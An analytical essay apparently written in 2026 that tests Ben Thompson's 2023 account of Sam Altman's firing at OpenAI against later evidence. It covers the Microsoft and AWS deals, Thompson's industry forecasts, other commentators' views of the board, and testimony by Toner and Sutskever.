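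Microsoft's hold on OpenAI's business loosened quickly afterwards. Six days after the October deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. In February 2026, AWS became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which follows the company for its customers, thought that in the April deal Microsoft mostly approved what was already happening.

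The day after the April deal, Thompson wrote on Stratechery that it made "a lot of sense for both sides". Many businesses wanted AI models on the cloud they already used, so selling OpenAI's models only through Azure had held OpenAI back and helped Anthropic. Thompson thought the most important term was that Microsoft remained a major shareholder. Exclusivity was "actively damaging" that investment, so Microsoft gave up an advantage for Azure to protect it. In November 2023 he had seen unique access to OpenAI's technology as Microsoft's main gain, but by 2026 he thought Microsoft was better off sharing that access.

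### Thompson's forecasts

The November article also made predictions about the wider industry. Thompson expected AI to be a sustaining innovation in the short to medium term, because only the largest companies could afford it. He takes the term from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who distinguishes sustaining innovations from disruptive ones. Sustaining innovations improve what established companies already sell and so tend to strengthen them, while disruptive innovations are at first too poor for those companies' main products, which gives newcomers time to grow.

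| Forecast in November 2023 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Much of OpenAI's staff will move to Microsoft | Altman went back and the staff stayed | Wrong |
| Microsoft "now owns the full stack" | It still relied on OpenAI for its main models and later lost exclusivity | Wrong |
| Azure is the obvious choice for developers over OpenAI's own service | Many start-ups use OpenAI's service directly | Doubtful |
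| Anthropic looks "increasingly tenuous" on its own and would fit inside AWS | It stayed independent and listed its shares in November 2026 | Wrong |
| OpenAI is less likely to join the five largest technology companies | Its revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025 | Wrong so far |
| AI will mainly benefit the biggest companies | They profited, but so did two newcomers | Half right |

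The first two misses share one mistaken assumption, that Altman's team would end up at Microsoft. The evidence on developers is weak. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, agreed with Thompson in April 2026 that start-ups very commonly use AWS for ordinary computing and OpenAI's own service for AI. But Garman has an interest in saying so, and what is common among start-ups may not be common among larger companies.

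The forecast about Anthropic is the clearest failure. Thompson doubted that Anthropic could compete alone against a company with Microsoft's money and chips, but it raised that kind of money without selling itself. devtake, a technology news site, reports that Google committed up to $40 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, and that Amazon also added to its stake. In November, *Fortune* (2026) reported that the trading firm Jane Street stood to gain $35 billion on its Anthropic shares. By April, according to *AI*, Thompson's index of his posts on the subject, OpenAI had written an internal memo about how to compete with Anthropic for business customers.

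Thompson was right that AI would cost too much for most newcomers, but he underestimated how willing the largest companies would be to fund AI developed by others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft now earn money from OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers, shareholders or both, so incumbents have benefited in the kind of way he predicted. But OpenAI's implied value had reached $500 billion by October 2025, and a purely sustaining innovation would not have produced such a large new company so quickly.

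### What Nadella gained

Nadella's investment in OpenAI brought Microsoft large financial gains. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023, and its stake was worth roughly ten times that by October 2025. Quartz (2026) reports trial testimony that Microsoft had also collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship. The Information, cited by GeekWire, reported that OpenAI's future revenue-share payments were capped at $38 billion. Siegler's *Why Microsoft Pushed OpenAI Aside* calls the investment one of the best in history.

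Little of this came from the weekend in November 2023. In January, ten months before the firing, Smith had sent Microsoft's board a memo that already projected a return of $92 billion. Nadella kept the investment from collapsing that weekend, which mattered a great deal, but he did not acquire OpenAI.

Nadella did not gain control of OpenAI. He testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). That testimony helped his defence, but the AWS deals support it. He also said Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams went short of computing power while it took on "a massive dependency on OpenAI". Some shareholders now think Microsoft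 gave up too much. A lawsuit described in Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* alleges that executives promoted the partnership while Microsoft fell behind other AI developers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (2026), Thompson first asked Nadella whether he was happy with Microsoft's position.

Nadella had seen the danger by April 2022. As Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had built its personal computers around Microsoft's software, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry. In October 2025, the month Microsoft secured its 27 per cent stake, Thompson likewise wrote in Stratechery's *It’s OpenAI’s World, We’re Just Living in It* that the best analogy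 for OpenAI's ambitions was Microsoft when Windows controlled the PC industry.

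## Thompson and other commentators on the safety-minded board

Thompson blamed OpenAI's structure for the crisis and largely excused the directors. In his November article on Stratechery, he argued that the board was "in fact doing its job" when it fired Altman, because it answered to the charity's mission rather than to investors. He even credited the directors with an "admirable willingness" to stick to their convictions. Later evidence supports his view of the board's authority, but gives less support to the explanation he borrowed for the firing, that it came from a struggle between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it.

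### Thompson's doubts about AI alarm

Thompson acknowledged that the firing "very well could have been for cause", meaning that Altman's conduct may have warranted it. On this point he endorsed Eric Newcomer, a journalist who covers start-ups. Newcomer reported in *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* that some directors felt unable to oversee the company because they could not believe what Altman told them. Newcomer asked everyone to slow down and get more facts.

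Thompson also had a reason to distrust his first reaction. He had publicly opposed both calls to regulate AI and the "doomers", who think advanced AI may well destroy humanity. A story in which doomers wrecked a successful company fit these views, and he wrote that he was "wary of a narrative that confirms my priors".

He had explained that opposition a few weeks earlier in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, an attack on President Biden's executive order on AI. He argued that regulation works best after a technology is invented, because nobody can foresee how people will use it. He also suspected the motives of AI companies that asked for regulation, because rules tend to protect whoever is already ahead. As evidence, he counted the signatures on a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Google had 81 signatories, OpenAI 30 and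 Anthropic 15, while Apple and Amazon, which he thought were waiting for the market to come to them, had none. He noted that the signatories were apparently not concerned enough to stop work. The count is weak evidence, since companies with large AI labs also employ more people who have thought about the risk.

Altman signed that statement, so Thompson's suspicion applied to him at least as much as to the people who later fired him. A wish to shut out competitors explains the directors' actions less well, because the independent ones held no equity and their vote put OpenAI's lead at risk.

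The publicity for Thompson's follow-ups was harsher. Stratechery's summary referred to a "problematic board", and his podcast notes referred to "Not-So-Effective Altruists". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time people give, and its donors were early funders of research on AI risk. Timothy B. Lee traced the movement's links to the board in Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation devoted to effective altruism, gave OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years. Toner had worked at the foundation, which also funded her research centre at Georgetown, and McCauley sat on the board of a charity it supported. Lee described no such ties for Sutskever or D'Angelo, who also voted to fire Altman.

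### What other commentators thought the board was for

Newcomer, Lee and four others are useful to compare with Thompson. Casey Newton, the founder of Platformer, asked whether a board that had failed as an institution might still have had a point. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote about the irony of OpenAI's structure in *No one person should be trusted here*. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, condemned the directors in an opinion piece for The Information. Newcomer, Lee, Newton, Marcus and Khosla all wrote before Altman's return was settled. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter covers AI in great detail, published *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* just after it.

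| | What the board was for | Was it right to act? | What its defeat showed or would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | The charity's mission, whatever the cost in money | It had the authority and may have had cause | A board without capital has no leverage |
| Newcomer | The public interest, even against investors | Too early to say, but the loss of trust was serious | Altman could gain more power at another company |
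| Mowshowitz | Control of the company through the power to fire its chief executive | Yes, but it explained itself terribly | Little yet, because neither side won full control |
| Newton | Safe AI ahead of money, and care of OpenAI as an institution | Right to worry, wrong in almost everything else | Other companies would avoid unusual structures |
| Lee | The mission of benefiting humanity | Sincere but self-defeating | Power would pass to Altman, Microsoft and Google |
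| Marcus | Looking out for humanity without a financial interest | It depended on reasons nobody had disclosed | The commercial arm controlled the charity |
| Khosla | By implication, support for the founders | No | The wrong board can damage a company and delay AI's benefits |

Thompson sided with those who defended the board's authority. Newcomer made the best case for that authority, arguing that Altman could hardly object when the nonprofit exercised its power, because he had told Congress that it governed OpenAI and had used that fact to defend the company's reputation. Newcomer thought the whole point of such a board was that it could frustrate investors.

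Khosla did not answer this argument. He judged the directors as if they ran an ordinary start-up, blamed their "religion" of effective altruism, and wrote that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones. Thompson shared some of Khosla's distrust of effective altruism but had much less faith in founders. He thought Altman's apparent move to Microsoft supported the idea that Altman mainly wanted power over AI.

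### Whether the board's authority could do any good

Thompson disagreed with the board's defenders about what its authority could achieve. He thought firing Altman had simply handed OpenAI's work to Microsoft. Lee similarly argued that if OpenAI stopped selling its technology aggressively, it could no longer afford to employ hundreds of top researchers or train new models. The researchers would leave, and AI would advance just as fast at companies that might care less about safety.

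Mowshowitz thought the board would have lost its authority by failing to use it. He argued that directors have only one real power over a company, which is to choose who runs it and who sits on the board, and that a chief executive who knows this can make firing him so painful that the directors never dare. Mowshowitz believed Altman was also trying to change the board. In October 2023, Toner had co-written a paper that rated Anthropic's efforts to demonstrate its commitment to safety above OpenAI's. Mowshowitz quoted a *New York Times* report that Altman reprimanded her and that senior leaders, including Sutskever, discussed whether to remove her. In Mowshowitz's view, the directors could either fire Altman or let him finish taking control.

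Readers of his post asked why the directors had not filled the vacant seats with allies instead. Newton's follow-up, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, partly answers this by reporting that the board had been considering candidates, including Bret Taylor, but could not agree on any of them. The deadlock is not surprising, since Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats.

The directors may have lost because of the structure or because they handled the firing badly. In *OpenAI: Altman Returns*, Mowshowitz quoted the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger, who thought the staff might have accepted the firing if the board had given good reasons. Nobody can test this now. Even Shear, the chief executive the board had chosen, could not get a full explanation from it. According to Newton, the directors rushed to act once they had a majority because they expected Altman to muster enormous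 resources against them, and they failed to plan for the staff's disbelief.

Newton nonetheless thought the board would have lost even if it had communicated well, which is close to Thompson's view. The employees had a share sale at stake and jobs waiting at Microsoft, so an explanation alone might not have persuaded them, but the directors gave them almost nothing to weigh against those incentives.

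Thompson's claim that the board had no leverage was also too strong. According to Platformer, Altman's side first demanded that every director resign. By holding out for a few days, the board kept D'Angelo as a director and won an independent investigation and a say in choosing new directors. These gains were modest, but the board won them after nearly the whole company had turned against it, and Altman returned on worse terms than he first sought.

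### The two tribes

Thompson took his account of the quarrel from *The Atlantic*, which described a power struggle between two ideological extremes at OpenAI. One group wanted to commercialise AI quickly, and the other feared that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Altman had called the company's factions "tribes" in a 2019 email, and *The Atlantic* reported that ChatGPT's success upset an uneasy balance between them. Lee, who relied on the same article, added that OpenAI had moved computing power away from research to keep up with demand.

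Thompson was not certain that this explained the firing. He listed ChatGPT's growth, OpenAI's new platform for developers and Altman's outside plans for chips and hardware as possible causes, and added that the event that finally prompted it might not have been reported yet. But he organised his article around the two tribes and placed Shear in the cautious one, because Shear put the probability of AI doom at 5 to 50 per cent.

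Shear rejected this explanation the night he took the job, writing in a post quoted by Platformer that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had already told employees that the decision was not a response to the company's safety practices. But Sutskever had told staff that the removal was necessary to ensure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone. Some employees took this to mean that Altman was moving too fast, so the explanation in *The Atlantic* was reasonable that weekend.

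### The later evidence on the firing

The law firm WilmerHale completed the first detailed inquiry into the firing in March 2024, after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary published by OpenAI, the firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances as causes. It also concluded that the old board's announcement, which complained about Altman's candour, had accurately described the board's reasons.

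The review left open whether Altman deserved to lose his job. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had also acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer their concerns. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI released only a summary of the report. OpenAI had an interest in hearing that its products and finances were not to blame. The finding that the old board had told the truth about its reasons is more credible because it was less convenient for a company that had just rehired Altman.

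Toner has told much the same story since she left. In her resignation statement of 29 November 2023, which Mowshowitz reproduced, she said that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. In a May 2024 podcast interview, partly transcribed in the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she went further and accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases, outright lying to the board". She said that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

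According to *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, Mowshowitz's notes on the interview, Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board false information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. She also accused him of lying to other directors after her paper came out, to push her off the board. If this second accusation is true, it gives a good deal of support to Mowshowitz's reading of the firing. But Toner was both the target of that effort and one of the directors who fired Altman, and she said she could not share all her examples.

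Sutskever gave more detail under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* includes the opening of a memo he had written for the three independent directors. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. One or more of the directors had asked him to collect screenshots to support what he had already told them, so the memo was a case against Altman rather than a neutral inquiry.

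Sutskever testified at the trial in May 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). ChatGPT, the product that supposedly split the company, came out at the end of November 2022, less than a year before the firing, so if his memory is accurate, he was considering it before ChatGPT's release. He had also discussed it "for a long time" with Murati, who pressed for Altman's return once the board had acted. The two-tribes account doesn't explain much, because people changed sides too easily.

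Toner's testimony at the trial matched her earlier statements. According to *Fortune* (2026), she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever testified that he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, so his change of sides does not mean he had withdrawn his accusations. The jury did not rule on any of these matters.

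Brockman gave a milder account in his Stratechery interview of September 2026, describing interpersonal tensions. When Thompson asked whether ChatGPT's unexpected success had caused them, Brockman saw no "direct causal link", although he thought everyone felt the stakes more heavily as the technology advanced. Brockman is not a neutral source, since he resigned in support of Altman. His answer also doesn't address honesty, and the tensions he describes may include behavior that the other side calls lying.

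### What the evidence does to each reading

The board's announcement, WilmerHale's summary and the directors' later accounts suggest that the dispute was over honesty and oversight. None of them describes a particular model or product that the board wanted to stop. These sources are not fully independent, because Sutskever's memo informed the directors whose accounts now support his. AI risk is still relevant. Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, and Toner's complaint about safety processes concerns both honesty and risk. Directors who believe that their company may build something dangerous have more reason to worry when they cannot trust its chief executive.

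Newcomer had made this point during the weekend, when he wrote that the possibility of catastrophe "only amplifies" the danger of a breakdown in trust. He also doubted that the board was relying on a single incident, and Toner later confirmed that it was not. His account has held up best of the seven. Marcus at first reserved judgement on the board's reasons, but in *Not consistently candid* he argued that every new fact since 20 November 2023 had supported the board's original statement.

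Mowshowitz was partly right. Toner's accusation supports his view that Altman was trying to reshape the board, but Sutskever had doubted Altman for about a year by the time her paper appeared. The quarrel over the paper may explain why the directors acted in November, though it cannot explain why Sutskever wanted Altman gone. Mowshowitz has kept to his main conclusion, writing in *OpenAI #12* that Altman deserved to be fired for his conduct.

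Lee had assumed that all four directors voted to protect humanity from future attacks by superhuman AI, which the later evidence does not support. His warning about the consequences is still valid because it doesn't depend on the directors' motives. Khosla's argument holds up worst because it relies on those motives. Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, was not one of the directors with known ties to effective altruism, and people of any philosophy can object to lying. Toner's complaint about the Startup Fund suggests that Newton was right to ask what Altman had told the board about his outside businesses.

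The later evidence supports parts of Thompson's article but weakens its larger argument. WilmerHale agreed with him that the board had the authority to act, and his suggestion that it might have had cause looks better now than it did in 2023. He was also wise to distrust a story that suited him so well, although he still built much of his article on it. But directors of an ordinary company may also fire a chief executive who they believe is lying to them, so a dispute over honesty is weaker evidence against nonprofit control than a dispute over slowing down AI would have been.
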